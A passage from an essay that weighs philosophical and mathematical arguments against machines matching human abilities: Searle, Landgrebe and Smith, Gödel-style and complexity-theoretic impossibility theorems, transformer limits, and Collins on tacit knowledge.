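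Turing answered the claim that machines can't make mistakes by distinguishing mechanical faults from false conclusions. A machine that works perfectly will still sometimes reach false conclusions when it generalises from experience. He also argued that a machine could be the subject of its own thought, at least in the sense that it could help write its own programs or predict the effect of changing its own structure.

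An older claim is that machines can't do anything new. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him. He thought people believed machines couldn't surprise them because they assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He added that the teacher of a learning machine would often have little idea of what was going on inside it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it only follows orders its maker understands. His reply is relevant to whether machines can exceed human ability as well as whether they can match it, though a machine can surprise its maker without doing anything that is beyond people in general.

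These replies show that the critics' inference is weak, but not that a machine can do any particular X.

A related objection holds that people can't be machines because nobody can write down rules for what a person should do in every situation. Turing agreed that nobody can. But rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, differ from the laws of nature that govern a body, and failing to find those laws doesn't show that there are none. Turing had put a program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to a number they hadn't tried. The program was mechanical, even though an observer could not have worked out its laws.

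### Simulation and understanding

John Searle accepted that brains are machines. He argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that only a machine could think, but that it would have to be a brain or have internal causal powers equivalent to a brain's. He denied that running a program could ever be enough for thought. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives questions in Chinese. He follows a rulebook, written in English, for matching one set of symbols to another, and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand any Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either, because simulating understanding doesn't produce it, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anybody wet.

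In his Chinese room example, Searle assumes that the room gives good answers, so the example can't show that a machine would give bad ones. He thought the room lacked understanding, but the claim that a machine can do whatever a human can is about performance.

Whether simulating a task accomplishes it depends on the task. A program that simulates someone multiplying 317 by 913 produces the real answer, and a simulated chess player can win a real game. A simulated hand can't peel a real orange, but an embodied AI can use the simulation's outputs to control a physical hand.

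Searle's argument does not threaten parity in performance, because in his example the man in the room answers every question as well as a native speaker would. The argument does matter if people define a task so that it requires understanding, as they might with comforting a grieving friend. Even then, it counts only against machines that have nothing but the right program, since Searle allowed that a machine with the right causal powers could think.

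### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith attack parity more directly. Their book *Why machines will never rule the world*, first published in 2022, argues that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, and their 2026 essay defends that conclusion against its critics. They are strict materialists, so they accept the first premise. They claim that nobody can get the right equations for a brain's behaviour, but not that the behaviour would be uncomputable if somebody had them.

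They argue that computers run algorithms, and that algorithms implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living person in a natural and social environment, and mathematics can model such systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program can reproduce what these systems do. A complex system, in their sense, evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, never settles into equilibrium, behaves differently in different contexts, and has no fixed set of possible states.

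Their formal argument relies on *ergodicity*. Suppose a quantity X varies at random over time. One way to find its average is to follow a single case for a very long time, and another is to take a very large number of cases at one moment. The process is ergodic if both methods give the same answer:

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average over time for one case, and E[X] is the average over all cases. For rolls of a fair die, both averages are 3.5. In a non-ergodic process, the time average may not converge, or it may depend on where the case started and what has happened to it since.

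Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the difference with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses one ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their original wealth. The typical factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%.

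A player who starts with £100 has four equally likely histories after two rounds, ending with £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, but three of the four histories lose money. After 100 rounds the average is about £13,000, while a player with equal numbers of wins and losses has about 52 pence. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few enormous fortunes account for the high average.

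The connection with AI is through the way systems learn from examples. Training reduces the average error on n examples,

R̂ = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is the system's answer to example i, yᵢ is the correct answer and ℓ measures the error. Developers treat R̂ as an estimate of the error they should expect in use. The usual guarantee behind this estimate assumes that the examples and the later cases come from the same fixed distribution, meaning that each kind of case turns up with the same probability in both. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so the later cases will always include something that the examples did not represent. A low error in training then gives no guarantee of future success.

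They have three replies to the argument from physics:

- The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem, and the models that physics provides are very incomplete outside artificial or idealised settings.
- The argument shows that a computer could simulate a brain given its Hamiltonian and starting state. Nobody could obtain these for about 10^26 interacting particles, together with the surroundings with which the brain keeps exchanging energy and information.
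- Even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system. It would not be a model that could predict an open environment.

The reply about the missing Hamiltonian and starting state raises a serious problem for anyone who wants to simulate a brain particle by particle. The limit may even be principled for the exact starting state, since under quantum mechanics no one can measure the complete unknown state of a single object. But a person doesn't need a particular quantum state to speak English, and can still speak it after a cup of coffee has changed that state. The other two replies have less force against parity. Its defenders need only a machine that succeeds at human tasks, so Deutsch's principle doesn't have to hold for every physical system. A human being is also one history of a non-ergodic system. If a simulation of one brain, connected to a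 body, did what that person would do, it would have that person's abilities whether or not it could predict its environment.

Landgrebe and Smith are also unclear about what kind of limit they have found. They call artificial general intelligence mathematically impossible, which fits a principled limit. But later in the essay they write that simulation in principle is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models", which fits only a practical limit.

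### Does the argument rule out a trained machine?

The gamble is non-ergodic but easy to model. Its rules fit in one sentence, and a short program can calculate that a player should stake about a quarter of their wealth each round, which turns the typical loss into a typical gain of about 0.6%. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which in their view lack the recurrent patterns that make the gamble easy. If so, the lack of patterns, rather than non-ergodicity, would prevent a machine from modelling those systems.

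A process can be non-ergodic and still be learnable. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other 70%. The process is non-ergodic because the long-run share of heads is either 30% or 70%, while the average over both cases is 50%. But a learner that watches the tosses will soon be almost certain which coin it is, and can then predict them as well as anyone could.

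Engineers also probably don't need a predictive model of an intelligent system to build one. Evolution produced intelligent animals without such a model, and bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a trained AI is itself a mathematical model, even if its makers don't understand it, and they describe language models as huge implicit models. On this view, evolution shows that building an intelligent system doesn't require understanding it, but leaves open whether that system can be a computer program.

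But a program can act well in a complex system without modelling all of it. Nobody can forecast every gust of turbulence, but an autopilot keeps an aircraft level by measuring and correcting its tilt many times a second. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial and approximate models are possible, and such models may be good enough for many tasks. They need to show that some human ability requires more than these models, and their general description of complex systems doesn't identify one.

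People have to cope with the same changing world. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that intelligence is this ability. On their own materialist view, then, at least one kind of physical system has it. So they can't rest their case on the unpredictability of the world alone, and must also explain why a machine could not be given the brain's way of coping.

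The phrase "without any preparation" is too strong. An adult who handles an unfamiliar situation has decades of experience and a brain shaped by evolution. People also often handle new situations badly. If the future had nothing in common with the past, experience would be useless to humans as well.

The formal argument applies most clearly to a system that stops learning when its developers release it. A system that keeps learning can adjust as conditions change, and mathematicians have proved guarantees for such systems that don't assume a fixed distribution. Suppose a program has N advisers and chooses one to follow in each of T rounds. If it gives suitably less weight to advisers who have done badly, its expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best single adviser by at most √((T/2) × ln N), whatever the sequence of events. With 100 advisers and 10,000 rounds, the maximum is about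 152 extra mistakes, or roughly 1.5% of the rounds.

This guarantee is only as useful as the best of the 100 advisers, and Landgrebe and Smith could argue that any list of advisers programmers can write will eventually fail in an open world. They write that they "remain confident" that learning systems cannot stay reliable under sustained change, but they have not proved this. They also predict that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of words that were absent from their training material. Taken literally, that is already false, since chatbots can handle long messages, almost all of which are new. If they mean that machines will fail at new kinds of problem, the prediction is a reasonable one to test, but they would have to specify in advance which problems count as new.

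## What the impossibility theorems rule out, and for whom

Landgrebe and Smith argued from a general description of complex systems. Other critics of AI cite theorems, which are harder to dispute because a correct proof allows no exceptions among systems that meet the theorem's conditions. But people who cite a theorem against AI often don't check whether humans meet its conditions too. To refute the parity claim, a theorem would have to cover every machine anyone could build and exempt at least some humans. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected several dozen results in *Impossibility Results in AI* and found that some are too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit where they apply.

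### The halting problem

Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. He assumed that such a program exists and used it to build a second program about which the first is wrong.

1. Suppose that a program called Halts takes any program and any input, and always answers correctly whether that program would eventually stop on that input.
2. Write another program, Contrary, which takes the code of a program P. Contrary uses Halts to find out whether P would stop if P received its own code as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary loops forever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
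3. Run Contrary on its own code. If Halts answers that Contrary will stop, Contrary loops forever. If Halts answers that it will run forever, Contrary stops.
4. Halts is wrong in both cases, so no program can do what Halts was supposed to do.

The proof uses nothing about Halts except its answers, so it rules out any program that answers every case correctly, including a neural network, regardless of how it was trained. It doesn't rule out a program that sometimes answers "don't know", or one that is right about 99.9% of the programs people actually write. The proof also doesn't show that any single case is undecidable. For one particular program and input, either "yes" or "no" is correct, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which.

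Turing's proof would also apply to a person if a program could reproduce all of that person's answers. Otherwise, the proof would leave open whether people can work out, for every program, if it eventually stops, but experience suggests that they can't. In 2024 an online group of mathematicians and programmers finished working out which Turing machines with five internal states stop when started with no input. Their software settled nearly all the cases. Working out whether some six-state machines stop involves problems much like the Collatz conjecture, a puzzle about sequences of whole numbers that mathematicians tried to solve for more than 80 years without success.

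A limit that humans and machines share is no evidence that human ability is the ceiling for AI, either. Even if neither can judge every program, one may be able to judge far more than the other.

### Gödel, Lucas and Penrose

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. Let F be a formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic that proves only true statements. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to write a statement of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. If F proved G, then G would be false, but F proves only true statements. So F doesn't prove G, and G is true. By Gödel's second theorem, F also can't prove its own consistency (that its axioms and rules never lead to a contradiction).

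The halting proof also shows why F cannot prove some truths. Suppose F could prove every true statement of the form "this program never stops". A computer could then run any program while checking every possible proof in F, one after another. Eventually either the program would stop or the computer would find a proof that it never stops. The computer would then have solved the halting problem, which is impossible.

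The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1959 that Gödel's theorem shows minds are not machines, because for any machine that proves theorems, there is a formula it can't prove but a human mathematician can see to be true. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument. In a passage quoted in *Paradigms for computation*, he concluded that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound calculation procedure" to find out what is true.

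A mathematician can see that G is true only by knowing that F is consistent. Most mathematicians are confident that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent. But Lucas's argument requires them to know this about a system that captures all their own mathematical reasoning, and nobody does. Even experts can be wrong about much simpler systems. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms that Gottlob Frege had published as the logical foundation of arithmetic.

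A machine can also do most of what Lucas reserved for humans. F itself can prove "if F is consistent, then G". A mathematician derives G from this by also assuming that F is consistent, and a different machine could make the same assumption.

Turing had answered this kind of objection in 1950 by saying that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits. He accepted that a person could catch out a particular machine with a question of this kind, but added that nobody could beat all machines at once. C. H. Whiteley's reply to Lucas in 1962 used the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it. Other people can assert it consistently, but that doesn't make them better logicians than he is.

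### Accurate, trusted and human-level systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use self-reference to prove something narrower than Lucas's claim. They consider AI systems that may either answer a question or abstain, and they define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It can still reply "don't know".
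- A group *trusts* a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may come from a proof or from test results, and it may be mistaken.
- A system is *human-level* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance above zero of solving it too.

They prove that a system can have at most two of these properties. The simplest version of the proof concerns a system, A, that has to judge whether a program always stops. A always replies eventually, and it always gives the same reply to the same question.

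Let Q be a program that runs A on Q's own code. If A answers "always stops", Q loops forever. If A gives any other reply, including "don't know", Q stops. The answer "always stops" would therefore be wrong, and since A is accurate, it doesn't give that answer and Q stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can work out that Q stops, even though A can't give that answer.

A real system might answer at random or run forever on some questions, so the full proof uses a more elaborate program. Its input is a program P and a supposed step-by-step record of A examining P. It first checks the record, which takes a finite time. If the record is valid and ends with A answering that P always stops, the program runs P on this same input and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is accurate, P does stop whenever the program runs it, so the program always finishes.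 But if A could answer that this program always stops, the record of that answer, together with the program's own code, would be an input on which the program's output had to differ from itself. So A has no chance of correctly answering that the program always stops.

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit, in which A only has to judge whether a program stops within a given number of steps, say 10^30. Suppose a program runs A on its own code, stops if A answers that it won't stop in time, and loops forever otherwise. If A gave that answer early, the program would stop in time and A would be wrong. A must therefore abstain or keep working for almost the full 10^30 steps, which would take about 30,000 years on a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second. Someone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program won't stop in time.

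The main theorem applies only to accurate systems, so it doesn't cover current AI systems, which all make mistakes. A further result covers systems that always finish and whose probabilities only have to be roughly right. If such a system answers "halts" with probability p, the program's true chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p. Panigrahy and Sharan build a program that runs the system on the program's own code many times, loops forever if the system usually answers "halts", and halts otherwise. This program almost never halts if p is above one half, and halts at least 99% of the time if p is between zero and one half. No positive value of p is within 0.25 of the true chance, so the system has to abstain every time, even though a human can prove that the program halts with a probability of at least 99%.

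### Whether a second machine could solve the problem

The successful solver in the theorem is human, but the proof uses no fact about humans. It requires only that the solver assume A is accurate and follow a short argument. Suppose a second AI system, B, does both. B answers that Q always stops, which is correct as long as A is accurate. B's answer can't change what Q does, because Q runs A and not B.

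Panigrahy and Sharan discuss a similar case, in which engineers train a new version of A to solve the original problem. They reply, correctly, that someone could then build a new program around the new version, but each such program defeats only the system it refers to. The original A might even solve the problem the new program poses, if it assumed that its successor was accurate.

More information wouldn't help A. Even if A got the correct answer from B, A couldn't give it, because Q would then loop forever and make the answer false.

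People can get into the same position. Suppose Alice never says anything false, and someone asks her, "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" Answering "yes" would be false because her answer wasn't "no", and answering "no" would be false because it was, so she has to stay silent. Anyone who trusts her can correctly say that she won't answer "no". If a program could reproduce Alice's replies, someone could build a version of Q around her that she could not solve, but that a machine would solve if it assumed she never says anything false.

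So the theorem separates a system from those who trust it, whether they are people or machines. Panigrahy and Sharan write that they are not trying to show that human reasoning is strictly better, or to separate humans from every AI system. They also note that critics of Lucas and Penrose have pointed out that humans can't be certain of their own soundness.

The theorem is compatible with the weaker parity claim, that for every human task there is some machine that can do it, because B can do what A can't. It rules out the stronger claim that a single machine can do every human task, if that machine has to be accurate and trusted and if judging its own version of Q counts as a human task. The same limit applies to any accurate and trusted person whose replies a program could reproduce.

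Panigrahy and Sharan extend their result to nearly any question about what a program does, such as whether it will ever enter a state defined as harmful. This rules out a single perfect checker that everyone can rely on for every program. Brcic and Yampolskiy similarly conclude that logical limits rule out 100% guarantees of security. A checker that abstains on some strange programs could still be very useful.

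### The Ingenia theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly build human-like AI by training it on examples of human behaviour. They accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, so they don't deny parity in principle. But they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who remarked that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

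Their theorem is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what humans do in them. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. She has to find a program A, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a random situation that takes n bits to describe, B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be small and shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d. If there were 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them were human-like, guessing would succeed 1% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia would only have to do slightly better. She doesn't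 have to succeed on every attempt, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The input is a set of samples, each pairing a string of bits with a single further bit. The task is to determine whether a small, efficient program predicts the further bit perfectly or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, given a promise that one of these is true.

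Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. Anyone could give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were situations and behaviours, and test the resulting program on new samples. If the program did better than a coin toss, they could conclude that a perfect predictor exists, and if it didn't after enough attempts, that no good one does. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that problem is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

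"Intractable" here means NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose answers are easy to check. The P versus NP question is whether such problems have fast solutions, and most experts think they don't. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a complexity theorist doesn't expect to live to see a proof by people, machines or both together.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at most a "decoy", which may look impressive but will differ from humans in an exponentially large number of situations. They add that engineers can't avoid the problem by modelling language, perception and reasoning separately, because a fast way to build the parts and put them together would be a fast way to build the whole.

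### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof is about the wrong data. The informal description of Dr. Ingenia's problem concerns the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof needs her method to work on any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including those unrelated to humans. A method that fails on some of these distributions might still succeed on human behaviour.

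He tests the argument by replacing "human behaviour" with "image labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs for training and testing image recognition. Nothing in the mathematics changes, so the same proof would show that no one can feasibly learn to label ImageNet pictures. But a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. His simpler example is learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The argument would imply that this is intractable too, although it is obviously easy.

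This objection is convincing. The theorem shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but Van Rooij and colleagues need to show that human behaviour is a distribution on which every fast method fails. Guerzhoy compares the error to a mistake about SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. SAT is NP-hard in general but easy if every condition involves only two values, so someone who claims that a particular list is hard has to examine that list.

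*10 quick takes about AGI* makes the same distinction for NP-hard problems. If P is not equal to NP, even a superintelligence can't have a fast, exact method for every case of such a problem, but it may find a shortcut for a particular case. People and machines solve many NP-hard problems this way. According to Computational Complexity, AI and other advances already provide most of the practical benefits that would follow if P were equal to NP, while codes remain unbroken.

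If the Ingenia theorem applied to AI in the way van Rooij and colleagues suggest, it would also apply to humans. Children observe a limited amount of adult behaviour and learn to act in ways that other people recognise as human. Evolution has given them brains suited to human life, but engineers can also give a learning system a structure that suits its task, and the proof doesn't rule out such a structure for human behaviour.

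Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but Guerzhoy reports that they consider it significant that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample efficiently. He answers that these still include a huge number that look nothing like human behaviour.

Guerzhoy also considers how someone might repair the proof. People can carry out algorithms that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could learn the rule from examples. If human behaviour includes enough of this, part of it may be unlearnable. But people usually do such calculations with pen and paper, and the rule may be easy to learn if the data include the written steps. If the data leave out a secret key that the person used, no other human could predict the result either. Guerzhoy argues that nobody has proved human-like behaviour unlearnable, though he doesn't claim to have proved it learnable.

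*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they invoke: uncomputability, intractability, unlearnability, insufficient representational capacity or a category error. It also treats the Ingenia proof as flawed, but it cites Guerzhoy, so it adds little independent support for that view.

### Learning without assumptions

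Guerzhoy calls the assumptions built into a learning system its *inductive bias*. A network for images, for example, may start with a structure that makes it treat a cat in the left corner much like a cat in the right corner. A 2024 report in Neerlandistiek on a talk by van Rooij states the Ingenia theorem with the qualification "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and an inductive bias is roughly an assumption of this kind.

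The *no-free-lunch theorems* show why every learner needs to assume that some rules are more likely than others. Suppose three switches control a lamp. The switches have eight possible settings, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules for when the lamp is on. A learner sees what happens for six settings and has to predict the other two. Four rules fit what it has seen, and any pair of predictions will be completely right under one of them, half right under two and completely wrong under one. If all rules are equally likely, the learner will average 50%, the same as guessing, whether it prefers simple rules or complicated ones.

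The calculation applies equally to machines and people. It assumes that every rule is equally likely, but in the real world the lamp probably depends on one switch. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that some learners do better than others once the problems have more structure.

In other cases the information is missing from the data. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 can't work out what they are, and hearing the total a million times won't help. Brcic and Yampolskiy classify limits of this type as *indistinguishability*. These limits apply to any learner with the same data, but a person or machine with another source of information may avoid them. A robot with a sensor that humans lack and a human with a better microscope could each learn something that the other couldn't.

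### A limit on transformers

Some theorems apply to current AI systems and not to humans, but only because they concern a particular design, the *transformer*, which most language models use. A transformer reads its whole input at once and passes it through the same number of layers however long the input is. Each layer does many calculations side by side.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that in a single pass, a transformer can compute only what can be computed by TC⁰, a class of circuits with a fixed number of layers. The proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input. Some very hard problems are therefore out of reach in one pass. For many easier problems, the limit depends on a conjecture that most experts accept but nobody has proved.

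One of these easier problems is keeping track of five cups in a row. The transformer gets a long list of swaps and has to give the final order. If the conjecture is true, no transformer can do this in one pass for lists of every length. But a transformer can write down the order after each swap and read it back before the next, so that each pass has to deal with only one swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that letting a transformer write out intermediate steps lifts the limit. With slight changes to the standard design, a transformer can solve the cups problem, and any other problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, in a number of steps proportional to the input's length. If the number of steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. These results show what a transformer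 could do with the right settings, which training might not find.

The theorem also doesn't give the length at which a particular model will fail. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 7 rounds for 128 swaps, and each doubling of the list adds only one more. A transformer with dozens of layers might therefore have enough layers for any list people would use in practice, even though it would fail on long enough lists.

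This theorem doesn't apply to humans, because they can keep thinking for as long as a problem requires. But written steps help them for a similar reason, as in long multiplication on paper.

### Which systems each theorem covers

None of these theorems covers every possible machine while exempting humans, so none refutes the parity claim.

| Theorem | Systems it covers | Does it cover humans? | Kind of limit |
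|---|---|---|---|
| Halting problem | Every program that must answer all cases correctly | Yes, if a program could reproduce their answers | Principled |
| Gödel's theorems | Every consistent formal system with basic arithmetic and checkable proofs | Yes, if such a system captures their reasoning | Principled |
| Panigrahy and Sharan | Any one accurate system that others trust | Yes, if a program could reproduce their answers | Principled for that system, but not for others that trust it |
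| No free lunch | Every learner, if all possible rules are equally likely | Yes | Principled, but only under that assumption |
| Ingenia theorem | Every fast method that must learn from arbitrary data | Yes, if they must learn from arbitrary data | Principled for fast methods if NP-hard problems have no fast solutions, but unproved for human behaviour |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Transformers in a single pass | No | Principled for that design, and written steps avoid it |

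## Skills that need a body or a place in society

Several philosophers and sociologists have argued that the real obstacles for machines are everyday skills, such as tying a shoelace or knowing when to interrupt a colleague, because people can't write them down as instructions. The impossibility theorems don't cover these skills. Some of them seem to depend on having a body, and others on belonging to a society.

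### Knowing how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he attacked the view that intelligent action always begins with thinking about a fact or a rule. Suppose a cook has to consult a rule, at least silently, before she can cook well. She might pick a rule that doesn't suit the dish, so she also has to choose the rule well. If that takes another rule, choosing that one takes yet another, and she never starts cooking. Ryle concluded that knowing how is logically prior to knowing that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* puts it.

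According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, most philosophers since Ryle have agreed that knowing how to do something is largely independent of knowing facts. *Knowing how to* (Navarro, 2021) traces the present debate to a dissenting 2001 paper by Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson. They argued that someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way to ride. But the rider knows it in a practical form ("like this") that a manual can't convey, so both sides can accept that reading a manual isn't enough.

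Ryle's regress counts against anyone who hopes to produce a skill just by adding more written rules. It doesn't apply to machines themselves, because a computer's circuits carry out its program without consulting a rule about how to follow it.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, drew attention to *tacit knowledge*, meaning knowledge that people show in doing something but have not put, or cannot put, into words. He summed it up by writing that "we can know more than we can tell". Cyclists stay upright by steering towards the side on which they are falling, though few of them know that they do it. In a simplified model, a cyclist who leans at an angle θ while moving at speed v balances on a curve of radius

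r = v² / (g tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres a second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. At half that speed, it is about 7 metres. Polanyi pointed out that nobody learns to ride by studying this rule, because a rider can't measure the angle and do the calculation before falling off.

A machine can, however, because a motion sensor and a cheap processor can repeat the calculation hundreds of times a second. Polanyi's other favourite example was recognising a face, which people do without being able to say how. Nobody has found a rule for it, but neural networks learned to do it from labelled photographs. A machine may therefore be able to learn a skill from examples or by trial even if nobody can describe it well enough to program it.

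### Dreyfus on bodies and concerns

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that skill depends on having a body and on caring how things turn out. The early AI programs he criticised stored separate facts and applied rules to them, whereas a person who walks into a room notices what matters to her without listing its contents. She sees a chair as something to sit on because her knees bend and her legs get tired, and she ignores the number of threads in the carpet because nothing she wants depends on it. A program has no such needs, so its programmers would have to give it rules about which facts are relevant. When to apply those rules also depends on the situation, so the program would need further rules for that, and so on without end.

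Neural networks weakened this argument because they can learn what is relevant without a list of rules. Dreyfus recognised this but later argued that networks would still generalise wrongly. Any set of examples fits many rules, as with the lamp and its three switches. He thought a network would choose among them as people do only if it had a body, needs and pleasures like theirs.

Dreyfus's claim seems too strong, because language models have learned much of what people find relevant from text that people wrote, without having bodily needs such as rest. Even if he was right, his argument doesn't refute the parity claim, which is about machines with bodies. It implies that the machine would need the right kind of body and something that works like a concern. The score in reinforcement learning is a very limited version of such a concern. Dreyfus doubted that anyone could model enough of the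 human body and its needs, but that difficulty would be a practical limit.

### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins thought that Polanyi and his followers had treated several different things as one. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, and stressed that most real skills mix all three.

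Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that **relational tacit knowledge** goes unspoken "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realise what a beginner needs to hear. In the early 1970s, Collins studied scientists who were trying to copy a new kind of laser. They needed contact with someone who had built one, partly because written accounts left out details whose importance the writers hadn't noticed. People can put such knowledge into words a bit at a time. If a machine lacks it, the reason is usually that nobody has made collecting it a priority, since a patient interviewer with a budget could do so.

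**Somatic tacit knowledge** depends on the body, as in Collins's example of balancing on a bicycle. He argues that riders could follow Polanyi's rule for balancing if their brains worked faster or bicycles fell more slowly. A bicycle would take about two and a half times as long to fall over on the Moon, and on a small asteroid a rider might have time to do the calculation. Collins therefore thinks science can explain somatic knowledge in principle, even if riders can't use the explanation. Machines have also acquired some of this knowledge. In 2011 the Japanese roboticist Masahiko Yamaguchi demonstrated a small robot that balanced a bicycle by steering it. Where robots still lack somatic skills, the limit is practical.

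**Collective tacit knowledge** belongs to a society. A cyclist in traffic has to balance, but also has to know what a driver's glance means and when to give way despite having priority, and these conventions differ between Amsterdam and Delhi. Collins argues that people learn them by taking part in the society, and have to keep taking part because the conventions change. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, summarises Collins's picture of the individual as a parasite that feeds on society's knowledge. Collins gives baking as another example. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but he says it can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

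Collins believes that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee". He means that small advances on what we know now won't be enough. He denies making a prophecy, and accepts that tomorrow some genius may explain the social. By his own account, then, the limit is practical, although it may last much longer than most.

### Does only the collective kind resist machines?

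Collins's division is about what people can explain, so it doesn't by itself settle the parity claim, which is about what machines can do. A machine that learned the conventions of traffic from examples would, like a child, not need an explanation of them.

Traffic is now a fair test of whether machines can acquire this kind of knowledge. Holson, who set the household challenges for robots, notes in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that Waymo's driverless cars were on the roads in 2009 but that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Robots also deliver food commercially in several cities, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of what robots can do without human control. These machines cope with many conventions that nobody has written down in full. Collins could reply that the machines work only in places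 their makers have prepared, and that people help them when they get stuck. That would show that machines have less of this knowledge than people, but not that they can't acquire it.

Language is an even harder case for Collins, because its rules are a standard example of knowledge that belongs to a society, yet chatbots use it fluently. They often get the tone right in a condolence letter or a joke between colleagues. In a 2024 article, *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins acknowledged their startling improvement but argued that learning from the internet is different from growing up in a society. He also argued that chatbots produce fabrications as fluently as facts because they have no moral upbringing. Companies try to supply one through further training. He allowed that future systems might get something equivalent to a childhood.

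So far, machines have acquired social and bodily skills in the opposite order to the one Collins's division suggests. They learned to write a tactful letter before they could reliably put clothes in a washing machine. Collins may still be right that somatic knowledge is easier to explain, but how easily a skill can be explained is a poor guide to how soon a machine will have it.

Some of the remaining difference may come from social standing. Collins says that a martial artist could win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but that this would not be a "right" move, because the group decides what counts. If a young player bends a convention and others follow, the convention has changed, but people are more likely to call it an error if a machine does the same. Even this is not fixed, since researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that people began to use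 words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often in their talks after its release.

### How much can be learned from talk

Collins has also studied people who learn to talk about a practice without being able to do it. He calls this ability *interactional expertise* and tests it with a version of Turing's imitation game. A judge types questions to two people without seeing them. One belongs to the same group as the judge, and the other pretends to. The judge decides from their answers which one is pretending.

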